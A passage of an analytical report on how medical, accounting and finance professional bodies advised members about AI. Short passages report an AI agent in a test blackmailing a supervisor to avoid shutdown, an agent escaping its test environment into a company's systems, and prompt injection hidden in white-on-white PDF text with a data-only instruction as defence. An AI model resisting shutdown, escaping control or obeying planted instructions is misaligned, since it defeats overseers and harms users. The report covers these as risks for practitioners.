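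The trustees doubted that HIPAA was enough to protect patients' privacy. Many supposedly compliant tools remove names and other identifiers from records, but modern computers can often still identify the patient. Some companies had also advertised their software as "HIPAA compliant" when the law didn't apply to them. Doctors therefore face the same problem Needham described for lawyers.

The AMA paid more attention to security than the ABA did. The trustees described how an attacker could make a model give harmful advice by planting bad data in its training set, or could gain access to a hospital's records by using ChatGPT to write a convincing email. Their main example of the damage an attack can do was the February 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, which operates America's largest health care payment system. Criminals used ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until the victim pays,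 and disrupted prescriptions and payments for thousands of practices, hospitals and pharmacies. The trustees did not attribute the attack to AI, but it shows how far harm can spread when many doctors depend on one system.

### Who is liable when the AI is wrong?

The AMA's trustees called liability one of physicians' most serious concerns about AI, and the association openly sought to limit physicians' liability. Its policy assigns liability to whoever is best placed to know about a risk and prevent it. A developer whose AI diagnoses patients autonomously must accept liability for its failures and carry insurance. A hospital that requires doctors to use a system must accept liability if the requirement prevents them from avoiding harm. Anyone who imposes a "gag clause", a contract term that stops users from discussing a product's faults, becomes liable for the harm the product does.

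AMA policy was that doctors should not be liable if they neither knew nor had reason to know of concerns about a product. This is fair to a doctor whom a developer has misled. But the AMA's trustees warned that doctors who plead ignorance of a system will probably weaken their defence in court, and that careless selection of a tool could itself be negligence. The policy described the law the AMA wanted, so a doctor who needs practical advice should follow the warning, which described the law doctors were likely to face.

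A federal rule made the issue more urgent by requiring doctors and hospitals to make "reasonable efforts" to find and reduce discrimination by the algorithms they use. The AMA supported the ban on discrimination but strongly opposed the new liability. Its objection has some merit, because a small practice rarely has enough patients to detect a biased algorithm. But if doctors had no duty to look for bias, developers would hear about fewer problems.

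The trustees thought doctors might one day face claims for failing to use AI, as the ABA's committee thought lawyers might. In 2026 the AMA issued a framework for clinical AI liability, which called for clear accountability to protect patients and support responsible innovation.

### Insurers' use of AI

The AMA's most concrete examples of harm involve insurers. Many American patients need an insurer's approval before treatment, known as prior authorisation, and insurers increasingly use software to decide whether to give it. The AMA's trustees cited ProPublica's reporting that Cigna had denied 300,000 claims in two months after reviewing each for an average of 1.2 seconds. They also cited lawsuits against UnitedHealthcare and Humana, in which patients alleged that 90 per cent of one model's denials were wrong.

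Under the policy, a licensed physician in the relevant specialty would review any AI recommendation to deny or limit care, and would have to offer to discuss the case with the patient's own doctor before refusing care. Insurers would publish their rates of approval, denial and appeal, and audit their systems regularly. The Cigna figures suggest that a reviewer can take part in a decision without really considering it. The published rates are especially useful because a very high rate of successful appeals would help outsiders spot this.

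In June 2026 the AMA's delegates went further and opposed replacing a physician's review with AI in coverage decisions, even if the system is only partly autonomous. The AMA also said it would campaign for an audit whenever an insurer significantly changes its model, the training data or the clinical guidelines. TechTarget's *AMA takes aim at AI prior auth* linked the policy to a 2025 AMA survey in which 61 per cent of doctors reported alarm about insurers' AI, and to a disputed Medicare pilot that uses AI in prior authorisation.

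Patients and doctors largely share an interest in claims being approved, since a denial can leave the patient without treatment and the doctor without a fee. The AMA objected to some uses of AI in insurance, but it welcomed tools that reduce paperwork, and its trustees thought automated decisions might suit simple, low-risk cases.

### What the name "augmented intelligence" does

The AMA has preferred the term "augmented intelligence" for AI since adopting its first AI policy in 2018. According to Medical Xpress' *AMA adopts policy on augmented intelligence* (2018), the reasoning was that health care tools should enhance the decisions of physicians and patients. In its announcement that year, the AMA wrote of combining AI with "an irreplaceable human clinician". Becker's Hospital Review's *Why AMA refers to ‘augmented intelligence,’ not ‘artificial intelligence,’ in new policy* traced the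 choice of term to a report for the association's board.

The AMA's use of "augmented intelligence" is framing of the kind Entman described. The term describes a relationship in which a person remains in charge, whereas "artificial intelligence" names a technology. Anyone who accepts the AMA's term also accepts its remedy, which is to keep a person in charge. Both terms are abbreviated "AI", so a hurried reader may not notice the change.

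The term "augmented intelligence" suits a program that highlights a suspicious spot on a scan for a radiologist, but not one that renews a prescription by itself, because that program isn't augmenting a doctor's intelligence. The AMA had to broaden its wording in a June 2026 resolution, quoted in *AMA adopts policy pushing back on AI* (2026), to "autonomous and semiautonomous augmented and/or artificial intelligence". By November the AMA had used the ordinary term in a headline, which said that artificial intelligence can augment physicians "but don't call it doctor".

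### Can AI hold a medical licence?

By 2026 some American politicians and campaigners wanted AI to do part of a doctor's job. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026) listed a bill in Congress to let FDA-approved AI prescribe drugs, a Texas policy group's model law for autonomous AI providers, and a Utah pilot in which AI renewed prescriptions. Tyroch, a physician, proposed in March that the AMA draft model laws to stop AI from replacing doctors or obtaining its own licence.

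At their June meeting, American Medical Association (AMA) delegates ordered a study of how governments might regulate and license clinical AI. They also adopted policies that treat AI as an assistant to physicians rather than an autonomous decision-maker (Physicians Practice, *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight*, 2026). The AMA would work with specialists, regulators and developers on standards for clinical tools, so that doctors could see what evidence supports a tool's recommendation.

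In November the AMA adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. The association can't enforce this, because state legislatures decide who may practise medicine and state boards issue the licences. But the policy gives the AMA's lobbyists a clear position when a state considers a bill. It came a month after an AMA framework for AI agents. Under that framework, Bruce (2026) reported in *AMA*, AI would earn clinical authority through evidence.

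Besides lobbying, the AMA has a policy on medical education that commits it to prepare AI teaching materials for medical schools and to give practising doctors more access to training.

### The World Medical Association and the British Medical Association

The World Medical Association (WMA), a federation of national medical associations, used the AMA's preferred term, "augmented intelligence", in the title of its 2019 statement on AI. When it revised the statement in October 2025, it put both "artificial" and "augmented" in the title and adopted a principle of "physician in the loop", under which a physician keeps final authority over decisions that AI informs. Like the AMA, the WMA specified that the human in the loop should be a doctor.

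The British Medical Association (BMA) is a professional association and a trade union. In its October 2024 principles, it uses the ordinary term, artificial intelligence, and calls for thorough testing in clinical settings, clear legal liability, and a role for staff and patients in developing the tools. It also wants better training and better computer systems, which reflects how hard it is to add AI to the ageing equipment in many British hospitals. Insurers are a smaller concern in Britain, where most patients rely on the publicly funded National Health Service.

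### Patient safety or doctors' territory?

Policies that require a doctor's involvement also protect doctors' work. Sociologists use the term "professional jurisdiction" for the work that an occupation claims as its own and defends against rivals. The AMA's documents contain much evidence that its members were thinking about jurisdiction.

Before the trustees wrote Board Report 15, delegates had considered a resolution to ask physicians to educate patients and policymakers about the risks of relying on chatbots for information about "scope of practice", the legal limits on what each kind of health worker may do. The trustees took up the point and mentioned chatbots' advice on which type of professional is qualified to treat a condition. A chatbot could give a patient bad advice about this, but a physician could also lose a patient if a chatbot correctly advised seeing a nurse practitioner.

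The June 2026 resolution ordered the AMA to study licensed AI's "potential impact on the profession" as well as on the relationship between doctor and patient. Older AMA policy, which Tyroch's proposal reprints, opposes making physicians bear the cost of AI systems "without sufficient payment". An association can sincerely argue for patient safety while also pursuing its members' interests, but those interests are a reason to ask for evidence when the AMA says a physician must be involved.

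*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) covers a public dispute in August 2026 over an opinion article in the medical journal JAMA, co-written by Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser. Emanuel and his co-authors argued that generative AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They expected autonomous AI to be ready for some real medical work by 2030, and suggested that keeping a human in the loop may make outcomes worse.

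A doctor's review can make the results worse. Suppose an AI makes the right decision for 95 of 100 patients. If a doctor reviews all 100 decisions, corrects two of the five errors, and wrongly overrules the AI in six other cases, only 91 patients get the right decision. If the doctor instead corrects four errors and wrongly overrules the AI once, 98 do. Whether review helps depends on how often the doctor is right when the two disagree, and deskilling would make the doctor right less often.

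John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, replied that medicine is more than a set of such tasks. He called practising medicine "an art", doubted that performing a diagnostic test counts as doing it, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. An AMA framework published that week listed human connection and clinical judgement among physicians' lasting responsibilities. At the June meeting, Avani Patel, a physician from Mississippi, had also urged the AMA to affirm that AI should "augment, not replace physicians".

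The emergency room example suits Whyte's argument because the patient may need someone to examine them and act within minutes. Renewing a long-standing prescription is a harder case for the AMA. The task is narrow, researchers can measure the errors, and a patient who can't get an appointment may otherwise go without the drug. The AMA can reasonably ask for proof of safety before a state allows automated renewals. To justify a permanent rule that a physician must decide, it would also need to argue either that doctors' review will keep improving results or that patients are owed a human decision-maker even if it doesn't. Whyte's appeal to medicine as an art suggests the second argument, but many patients might prefer a more accurate decision-maker to a human one.

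## What did accounting bodies tell accountants?

Accounting bodies told their members to protect client data and check what AI produces, much as bar associations told lawyers. But they were more eager for members to start using AI, and they saw examining other companies' AI systems as a new line of business.

### Two messages in late 2023

The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) represents certified public accountants (CPAs), who hold state licenses. It gave members an early warning in *Generative AI and risks to CPA firms*, an October 2023 column by Sarah Beckett Ference in the Journal of Accountancy.

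Ference put confidentiality first. Anyone who types client data into a chatbot shares it with the chatbot's owner, who may suffer a breach and then try to disclaim liability. Her second concern was reliability. She thought ChatGPT could probably identify the American standard that governs lease accounting but might misapply it to a particular transaction. On a tax question, it might draw on good and bad websites without being able to tell them apart.

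She recommended that firms list the tasks for which staff may use AI, and ban them from entering any confidential information into AI tools. She said staff should be as careful with a prompt as with a social media post, review AI output as they would a colleague's work, and perhaps tell their supervisor when AI has helped, so that the supervisor knows to check. She mentioned bias only in a remark about recruitment.

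A month later CPA.com, the AICPA's business and technology subsidiary, published a far more enthusiastic guide, the *Generative AI Toolkit*. The first of its seven steps is "Experiment". CPA.com urged firms to open an account with ChatGPT or a similar tool as soon as possible, but to keep personal information out of it for now. It cited OpenAI research that found 100 per cent of accountants' tasks exposed to the technology, but presented this as part of "digital transformation". It also listed relief from the profession's staff shortage among the benefits.

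CPA.com also covered the risks, in more detail than Ference. Its five main considerations were privacy, transparency, bias, human review and limits on use. A longer technical list included deepfakes, poisoned training data and "AI Alignment and Excessive Agency", the danger that a system behaves in ways its users didn't intend. To reduce that danger, CPA.com recommended regular testing and fewer permissions. It argued against banning AI, because staff might then use it on their own unsecured devices.

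Some of the advice was wrong or too hopeful. CPA.com told readers that anything they entered into ChatGPT "becomes public domain". The provider receives the data and may train on it, which is a serious exposure but isn't publication. CPA.com also suggested that a firm could prevent hallucinations by limiting a tool to reliable sources, such as the tax code. Within a year, the Stanford-led study of legal research tools showed that this reduces false answers but doesn't eliminate them.

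### The insurer behind the column

Ference was a risk control director at CNA, an insurance group. A CNA company underwrites the AICPA's professional liability insurance programme, which the broker Aon administers. Ference's column, *Generative AI and risks to CPA firms*, also appears on the programme's website, with a notice that CNA is "solely responsible for its content".

The arrangement has lasted. A CNA lawyer wrote the magazine's April 2025 column on telling clients about AI. Nicole Graham, a risk consultant at Aon, wrote Journal of Accountancy's *Drafting an AI policy that actually works* in July 2026. Ference returned that year to discuss AI policies on the Journal of Accountancy podcast *From estate planning to AI*.

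A liability insurer has good reason to want accurate work, since it may have to pay when a client sues over a mistake, and it knows a lot about how accountants get sued. It has less reason to warn about harms that don't lead to claims. For example, clients have no grounds to sue a firm for hiring fewer trainees because of AI, and Ference didn't discuss jobs.

The insurer's influence probably doesn't explain why confidentiality came first, because CPA.com also put privacy at the top of its list. That influence is easier to see in the reasons the columnists gave. Graham told firms to verify AI-generated research against primary sources such as the tax code, partly because this "supports defensible working papers" if a claim or complaint follows. She also advised them to record their prompts, how they verified the output and who reviewed it. She warned that after an unchecked error "a client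 will come after the firm, not the AI tool". In Entman's terms, the harm is partly the lawsuit the firm would face.

Graham relaxed one of Ference's rules, the ban on putting confidential information into any AI tool. She advised firms to restrict such information where outsiders could get access and nobody had removed the identifying details. The AMA had also dropped a similar ban.

CPA.com had its own commercial interests. It runs a start-up accelerator that was about to admit a group of AI companies, and its toolkit quotes executives who sell accounting software. In 2026 the AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, also ran *What AI agents mean for CPA firms*, an explainer by a company that makes AI agents, though it labelled the piece an advertising supplement.

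### Five existing principles

The international ethics board for accountants, IESBA, addressed AI before ChatGPT existed. According to Strategic Finance's *Ethical principles apply to AI*, IESBA published a paper in March 2022 on applying its code to AI, and approved technology revisions to the code in April 2023. The revisions cover technology in general.

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) drafted revisions to its code that listed factors accountants should weigh when deciding whether they can reasonably rely on a tool's output. Two large associations, the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) and Chartered Accountants Australia and New Zealand (CA ANZ), supported this in their *Submission on IESBA's ED Proposed Technology-related Revisions to the Code* (2022), but predicted "considerable subjectivity and inconsistency". They asked the board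 to help accountants who must judge technology they don't have the expertise to assess, and to mention the risks of not using technology.

IESBA's code has five principles: integrity, objectivity, professional competence and due care, confidentiality, and professional behaviour. Accountants must look for anything that threatens their compliance with a principle, judge how serious the threat is, and reduce it to an acceptable level. The South African Institute of Chartered Accountants (SAICA) worked through all five for generative AI in SAICA's *Professional Ethical Responsibilities in the use and adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence*:

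| Principle | What SAICA asks of members who use generative AI |
|---|---|
| Integrity | Disclose that AI helped with an analysis or report, and validate the output |
| Objectivity | Look for bias, and don't accept a report because it sounds authoritative |
| Competence and due care | Keep learning what the tools can and can't do, and explain their limits to clients |
| Confidentiality | Keep client and employer data out of tools that nobody has vetted |
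| Professional behaviour | Obey privacy and copyright law, and avoid errors that would discredit the profession |

The guide is advice, but SAICA can punish members who break the underlying code.

SAICA also counted accountants' own enthusiasm as a threat. Members who want the promised savings from AI have a self-interest in believing they are real, and a "GenAI frenzy" could lead them to recommend systems that don't suit their clients. This warning usefully balances CPA.com's advice to start experimenting.

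SAICA was less realistic when it said it was essential for accountants to validate a model's training data and algorithms. It allowed them to consult experts, but an expert can't inspect data that a developer won't release. Pennsylvania's lawyers face the same problem. SAICA did follow its own advice on openness by acknowledging the use of Perplexity AI, a search engine built on language models, to find and rewrite some of the material.

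### Is it riskier to wait?

The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) held roundtables in spring 2024 to help it write ethics training on AI. More than 40 people took part, from accountancy, industry, policy and universities. ICAEW's *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) lists "Inaction" as the first risk. Some participants compared failing to use AI to losing an arms race. Participants with a medical background said that medicine is more cautious because a mistake can injure a patient, whereas accountants expect early adopters to gain an advantage over competitors.

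The ABA's committee had only imagined that lawyers might one day fail clients by avoiding AI. ICAEW's participants and a 2026 Journal of Accountancy podcast, *Differentiating agentic and generative AI*, told accountants that delay was already a risk. This advice may be right for a firm whose competitors are getting faster. But unlike lost business, which harms the firm, a wrong set of accounts can harm investors who never chose the firm or its software.

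ICAEW's participants also saw a danger that finance directors under pressure from investors would buy AI because others had, before anyone had worked out what could go wrong. One participant described a client who had used ChatGPT to draft a policy for regulators. The draft was full of invented content, which the participant's colleagues caught just in time.

The group disagreed about whether the code's principles were enough for AI or whether accountants needed specific guidelines. They agreed that worked cases would help more than another set of principles.

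Participants were also sceptical about human oversight. A firm that has paid for AI will probably try to recover the cost by employing fewer people, so each remaining person must check more output. One participant asked how often anyone would then do a proper check. Others feared that the reviewer would become a "human ethical crumple zone", taking the blame for the system's failures and so protecting the company that made it. Deskilling would weaken the checks further, because trainees who rely on AI may never gain the experience to handle unusual cases.

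### Borrowing the lawyers' test for consent

SAICA's members must be open about using AI. In the April 2025 Journal of Accountancy column *Should I disclose my use of gen AI to clients?*, J. Michael Reese, a lawyer at CNA, found no specific federal law or professional standard that required American CPAs to tell clients about generative AI. Some states required some disclosure, and a separate federal rule could require a client's consent before a CPA shared tax return information.

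Reese still recommended openness, partly as self-protection. If AI-assisted work turns out to be wrong, a client who didn't know about the AI may feel deliberately deceived. The client's lawyers could then argue incompetence or even fraud. He doubted that the lack of an accounting standard would help a firm accused of failing to review the work.

He referred CPAs to the ABA's Formal Opinion 512 for the wording of a consent form. A standard sentence in an engagement letter does not meet the opinion's test of informed consent. He found a similar idea in the conflicts of interest section of the AICPA's own code, which distinguishes general consent from specific consent. For specific consent, the accountant must explain enough for the client to make an informed decision.

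The borrowing makes sense, since both professions hold clients' secrets, but Reese applied the test more widely. The ABA's requirement concerned self-learning tools, whereas Reese suggested informed consent to CPAs who wanted a consent form for any kind of generative AI. An accountant who followed him might therefore ask clients for consent more often than a lawyer has to. CPA.com's narrower advice in 2023 was to get specific consent before sharing a client's confidential information with an outside vendor, including an AI company.

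Graham's 2026 column shows how easily the idea can weaken in practice. She referred readers to Reese, but also suggested adding a line to every engagement letter saying that the firm may use AI. This is easy for a small firm to do and better than no disclosure, but it would not amount to informed consent under the ABA's test.

In October 2025, the AICPA published its own *Guidelines for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* for one specialty, forensic and valuation work, which includes estimating what a business is worth. Only members can download the guidelines, which the AICPA describes as "neither authoritative guidance nor standards".

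### Fifteen risks in 2026

By February 2026 the magazine's list of dangers had grown. Wesley Hartman, a technology consultant, named 15 "in no particular order" in Journal of Accountancy's *AI risks CPAs should know*. Many had already appeared in 2023, in Ference's column or CPA.com's toolkit:

| Coverage in 2023 | Risks on Hartman's list |
|---|---|
| In both the column and the toolkit | Hallucinations, loss of privacy, relying on AI too much to think critically |
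| Mainly in the toolkit | Hackers, deepfakes, prompt injection, staff use of unapproved tools ("shadow AI") |
| Touched on in the toolkit | Disruption of work, sycophancy, scheming |
| In neither | Systems nobody can fully explain, an investment bubble, "AI slop", loss of entry-level jobs, environmental damage |

The new risks go well beyond a firm's liability. CPA.com had welcomed automation as a solution to the staff shortage, but Hartman worried that trainees would no longer get the simple tasks that teach them the job. He also described "work slop", long AI-written emails that make the sender look productive and waste the reader's time. His list does not include bias, which CPA.com had named as one of its five main considerations.

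The most surprising entry for an accounting magazine is scheming, which Hartman described as an AI system secretly pursuing a different goal from the one its user set. He cited a test in which researchers gave an AI agent access to a company's emails. The agent found plans to shut it down and tried to blackmail the supervisor responsible. Hartman advised CPAs to limit what an AI tool can access and do.

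The same limits would help with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the AI will read. A client's PDF might contain white text on a white background, which a person can't see but a model may follow. Hartman suggested telling the model that everything in the file is data, not instructions. This may help, but it is a weak defence, because the model receives both the warning and the attack as text and may follow either. A tool that can't send emails or open other clients' files will do less damage if the attack works.

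His advice on deepfakes was more practical. Scammers have imitated a chief financial officer to get an employee to transfer money, so he proposed that colleagues agree on code words for certain transactions. A code word works however good the imitation is. He also suggested asking callers to cover half their face with an identity card, but this only helps until deepfake software can handle it.

In August 2026, CPA.com told accountants in its newsletter *Rethinking work, skills and trust with AI* that an AI agent OpenAI was testing had escaped its test environment and spent about two and a half days inside the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. CPA.com noted that nobody had directed the agent to attack. It then advised accounting firms on their own security, pointing to client portals, tax software and payroll connections that an intruder might use. It said firms that could show good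 controls would have something to offer clients and insurers. The advice is useful, but CPA.com makes accounting firms responsible for the remedy and asks nothing of OpenAI.

The newsletter also reported that senior finance staff spend an average of 13 hours a week checking AI output. The figure comes from a survey commissioned by Sage, which sells accounting software and promotes its AI as easy to check, so it may be too high. If the figure is roughly right, independent verification takes up much of the time that AI saves.

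The case for keeping a person involved changed. In 2023 Ference argued that AI lacked human understanding and judgement. By July 2026 CPA.com was telling firms, in *AI is changing professional judgment. Now what?*, that those charging premium rates for reasoning were "pricing a commodity". It said AI could not provide a signature or a named person who answers to clients and regulators. The later argument will still hold as models improve, but it only establishes that someone must take the blame, not that the person signing will improve the work.

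### Accountants as examiners of other firms' AI

Accountants also hope to be paid for examining AI that other companies build or use. In an assurance engagement, an independent accountant examines something and reports on whether it meets stated criteria, as auditors do with the company accounts that investors rely on. In a 2023 list of precautions, CPA.com suggested that firms ask their AI vendors for such a report from a licensed CPA firm, a suggestion that also promoted its members' services.

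Accounting bodies later campaigned on this idea. In July 2025, CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* announced a joint paper with the AICPA on the subject. *A new frontier*, a November 2025 feature in the Journal of Accountancy, told members that AI "has a trust problem" and that CPAs had the skills to address it.

According to the feature, an examination of AI would probably be modeled on the existing SOC 2 report, in which a CPA examines a technology company's controls over areas such as security and privacy. For AI, the examiner could add criteria from published frameworks, including one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA expected examiners to look mainly at how well the system works if the client developed it, and at governance if the client only uses it.

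This could ease the problem that Needham raised about lawyers, who must investigate products they can't see inside. One accountant could examine a vendor's systems, and thousands of law firms, hospitals and accounting firms could read the report. But there is no comprehensive framework for deciding what to examine, so the vendor first considers which risks it wants to address, which Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware calls "scope negotiation". A vendor could therefore pay for a report on data security alone, and a hurried customer might take it as evidence that the product's answers are accurate.

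ICAEW's participants raised the harder problem that auditors need to explain how they reached a conclusion but may not know how their AI tools work. Some vendors refuse to reveal this, and leading AI developers admit that they don't fully understand their own models. Britain's audit regulator also wanted firms to show that someone else could repeat the procedure. Some firms had staff run the same prompt several times and use the average response. This makes the result more consistent, but it doesn't correct a mistake the model makes every time. Even without knowing how a system works, an examiner can test its outputs against known answers and check who is allowed to change the system, though this gives less certainty about cases outside the test.

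An accounting firm may also end up examining its own work. SAICA warned of this "self-review threat" because many firms now advise clients on installing AI. Suppose a firm helps a bank design a system for approving loans, then accepts a fee to report on whether the system is reliable. To report honestly, its staff would have to criticise their colleagues' choices. IESBA tightened its independence standards on when a firm may provide technology services to a client it also audits. The changes apply to audits of financial periods that began on or after 15 December 2024.

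## What did finance bodies tell investment professionals and advisers?

Finance bodies emphasized different risks. CFA Institute, which writes mainly for fund managers and analysts, focused most on models that nobody can explain and, later, on many firms relying on the same models. The bodies that certify financial planners gave more attention to false output and exposed client data, as bar associations had done.

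No single association represents everyone who works in finance. CFA Institute awards a credential that more than 190,000 investment professionals held in 2022. CFP Board certifies financial planners in the United States, and the Financial Planning Standards Board (FPSB) owns the same certification elsewhere. CFA Institute and CFP Board can withdraw their credentials from people who break their codes, but those people can often keep working in finance. FINRA has more power over brokerage firms because it can fine or expel them. Actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds, have their own bodies.

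### CFA Institute's starting point

CFA Institute published Rhodri Preece's *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence in Investment Management* on 14 October 2022, less than seven weeks before ChatGPT's release. The paper discusses machine learning programs that pick shares, predict losses, place trades or match investments to clients. It groups the ethical issues under four headings: data integrity, accuracy, transparency and accountability.

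Data integrity covered privacy and bias. For example, a program that sorts people by credit risk may misjudge a group because few of its members appear in the historical data.

Preece mostly used "accuracy" to mean that a model should work on data it had not seen before, and invented facts were not on the list. A common failure is overfitting, in which a model learns random noise in past data along with the real patterns. Such a model has "perfect hindsight but poor foresight", so it can match last year's prices closely but lose money next year.

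Preece connected these issues to duties in CFA Institute's existing code:

| Duty | What it requires of someone who uses AI |
|---|---|
| Suitability | Regularly test programs that select investments, to see whether their choices still fit the client's goals and limits |
| Reasonable basis | Understand a model's assumptions and limitations, and investigate products bought from outside |
| Market integrity | Test trading programs for effects that distort prices, and keep the ability to override them |
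| Record keeping | Keep descriptions of the data, the model's specifications and the test results |
| Conflicts of interest | Make sure that fees don't improperly influence automated recommendations |

The second duty explains much of CFA Institute's interest in explainability. Investment professionals need grounds for their decisions, and a model's output alone is weak grounds.

### Explaining what a model did

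Preece illustrated one remedy, Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the inputs that produced it. In his example, a model predicts an excess return of 5 per cent for the average international share and 6.5 per cent for a company called XYZ. The fund buys anything above 6 per cent, so XYZ qualifies. The method calculates each input's average effect on the prediction across different combinations of the other inputs. The ratio of XYZ's book value to its share price adds 0.4 percentage points, its asset turnover subtracts 0.15, and the contributions of all the inputs add up to the 1.5-point gap between XYZ and the average share. The manager can then tell a client which facts about the company most affected the prediction.

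This shows what moved the prediction, but not whether the prediction is any good. An overfitted model would get an equally tidy explanation.

Preece also recommended choosing a simpler model, such as a linear regression, when it performs about as well as a complicated one. Anyone can read the weight of each input in a linear regression directly. Using a simpler model is often better than explaining a complicated one afterwards, but this option doesn't help much with chatbots, because simple regressions can't write text such as a client letter.

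Wilson (2025), in the CFA Institute report *Explainable AI in Finance*, considered how the explanations people need from AI differ. A rejected borrower may want to hear that the bank would have approved the loan if their income had been $5,000 higher. A trader may prefer a heatmap that shows how a model arrived at a signal to buy or sell. Wilson also warned that different methods can produce different explanations of the same decision, and cited research suggesting that AI providers may pick whichever method hides a bias or satisfies a regulator.

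In her report, she describes hallucinations as making opaque models more dangerous. Her main example of an investor's loss predates ChatGPT. Bloomberg reported in 2019 that a Hong Kong entrepreneur had lost $20 million after relying on an AI investment platform.

### Model risk management

Financial firms had long asked such questions as part of model risk management, the practice of validating models before use and monitoring them afterwards. American bank regulators issued detailed guidance on it in 2011. Developers first write down a model's purpose and assumptions. People who didn't build it then look for faults, partly by testing it on new data. Any approval is for a particular use, and the firm keeps comparing the model's predictions with what happens. If a bank's model predicts that 2 per cent of loans will default and 4 per cent do, the bank has to find out why, and repair the model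 or stop using it.

Since October 2020, an American professional standard on modelling has similarly required actuaries to understand the models they rely on, including those built by others, and to take reasonable steps to limit the risk of relying on a bad one. The standard covers models in general, so it already applied when insurers began to use newer forms of AI.

FINRA's *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), the text of Regulatory Notice 24-09, mentions model risk management in connection with the duty to supervise but doesn't define it, presumably because brokerage firms knew the term. A firm that uses generative AI to review its employees' emails, for example, should have policies on model risk management, data privacy and integrity, and the model's reliability and accuracy. FINRA told firms to evaluate every generative AI tool before deploying it and said its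 rules still apply when the AI is a new feature in another company's software.

Chatbots are harder to validate than loan models. A bank can later compare a loan model's number with the result, but a chatbot can answer almost any question, and some of what it writes, such as a letter about retirement options, has no single correct version. The vendor may also change the model after the firm has tested it. FINRA did not explain in the notice how firms should deal with this, although it invited them to ask about rules they found ambiguous. Two years later, CFA Institute's three priorities for governance included better ways to validate models that keep learning after deployment, according to InvestmentNews' *CFA Institute unveils framework to help advisers navigate AI-driven market upheaval* (2026).

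### Herding

Even a well-tested model can cause trouble if everybody uses it. Herding happens when many investors buy or sell the same things at the same time, which can turn a fall in prices into a crash. In a 2022 footnote, Preece wrote that algorithms might act together and amplify market stress, and gave this as a reason to let people override the algorithms.

CFA Institute later wrote more about herding. It discussed the subject in an April 2025 letter to the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's market regulators (CFA Institute, 2025). In July 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Finance* (Naqvi, 2026) described "cognitive convergence", in which firms adopt similar models, training data and ways of making decisions, and so come to similar conclusions.

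Fund managers who follow the same model are more likely to make the same mistake at once. Suppose each of ten managers has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly selling a certain share today. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten sell is one in ten billion. If all ten follow the same model, it is one in ten. For real managers the chance is in between, since they read the same news and have always copied one another to some extent.

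Model risk management doesn't solve this problem, because each of the ten firms could test the model, find that it is right 90 per cent of the time, and reasonably approve it. Only someone who can see what all ten are using would notice the danger. CFA Institute therefore wanted oversight of the shared systems themselves, according to InvestmentNews. That is mostly a job for regulators and large technology suppliers, and an individual analyst can do little beyond keeping some independent judgement.

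It is uncertain how serious the danger will become. In one of Naqvi's four possible futures, AI speeds up investment work, people still oversee the main decisions, and markets behave much as they do now.

In its 2025 letter, CFA Institute also warned about AI that helps regulators make policy. It borrowed an example from the game Battleship, in which an AI might decide that the best way to win is to sacrifice every ship but one, so that the survivor can move freely. A person in charge of a financial system wouldn't accept the collapse of nearly every bank to make one bank safer, but an AI might recommend it unless someone had ruled it out. The institute concluded that such systems need explicit constraints as well as a clear goal.

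### What the planners' bodies advised

CFP Board already had a rule that covered AI. Its Technology Standard requires planners to use "reasonable care and judgment" when they select, use or recommend technology, according to PLANADVISER's *CFP Board Releases Technology Standard Guide for CFPs*. In January 2024, CFP Board confirmed that its guide to the standard applied to advanced AI tools (CFP Board, 2024).

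CFP Board's *Generative AI Ethics Guide* followed in February 2025. The first risk it describes is hallucination, such as when a chatbot presents an old industry forecast as the industry's actual performance. The guide then tells planners to check the output for accuracy, missing information, conflicts of interest and bias, in that order. Eight of the 23 checklist items concern client data, more than any other topic. When the guide came out, confidentiality was the "foremost" risk in InvestmentNews' *Gen AI keeps winning more advisors*.

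CFP Board raised explainability in one caution, telling planners to be careful about using generative AI to develop recommendations if they have limited access to the platform's data and algorithms. Its guide is about off-the-shelf products, which planners can rarely inspect, so the caution, read literally, applies to almost every recommendation a planner prepares with a chatbot. CFP Board did not specify how much care would be enough.

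CFP Board was unusually open about what its checklist left out. It acknowledged that AI has broader ethical implications for society, but said the checklist covered only obligations under its own code.

In June 2026 FPSB gave planners in other countries *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Financial Planning* (2026), which was stricter than CFP Board's guidance on two points. It told planners to disclose any use of AI in their services, even for writing to clients, and ideally before a client hires them. It also told them to keep client data out of public AI tools. CFP Board lets planners enter client information if the tool has privacy protections, and suggests pseudonyms as an additional safeguard.

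FPSB set out the human oversight it expected at each of six stages of financial planning. For example, when AI helps collect a client's information, the planner should confirm it by talking to the client. FPSB also advised against adopting AI mainly to cut costs, although much of the marketing for these products promotes such savings.

CFP Board's *Harnessing AI in the Financial Planning Profession* (2025) also considered the future of planners themselves. It described four versions of 2030 that differed in how far the public trusted AI advice and how much business technology companies took from traditional firms. CFP Board listed AI's future capabilities first among its uncertainties, yet it called the human planner "indispensable" in all four versions. That claim is hard to justify without knowing what AI will be able to do.

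### Did model risk management shape the warnings?

If finance's experience with models had shaped its guidance, its bodies should have stressed explainability, bias and herding more than invented facts. The main texts support this only in part:

| Source | Risks, in the order given | Main duties | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFA Institute, 2022 | Poor or biased data, inaccurate models, opacity, weak accountability | Suitability, reasonable basis, market integrity, records | Test and monitor models, and be able to explain them |
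| FINRA, 2024 | Inaccuracy, loss of privacy, bias, intellectual property, misuse by attackers | Supervision, standards for public communications | Evaluate tools before use and adopt policies |
| CFP Board, 2025 | Hallucinations, missing information, conflicts of interest, bias, exposed client data | Care, competence, confidentiality, integrity | Work through a checklist |
| FPSB, 2026 | Privacy and security, opacity, bias, over-reliance, unclear accountability | Putting the client first, diligence, confidentiality | Disclose AI use and oversee every stage |

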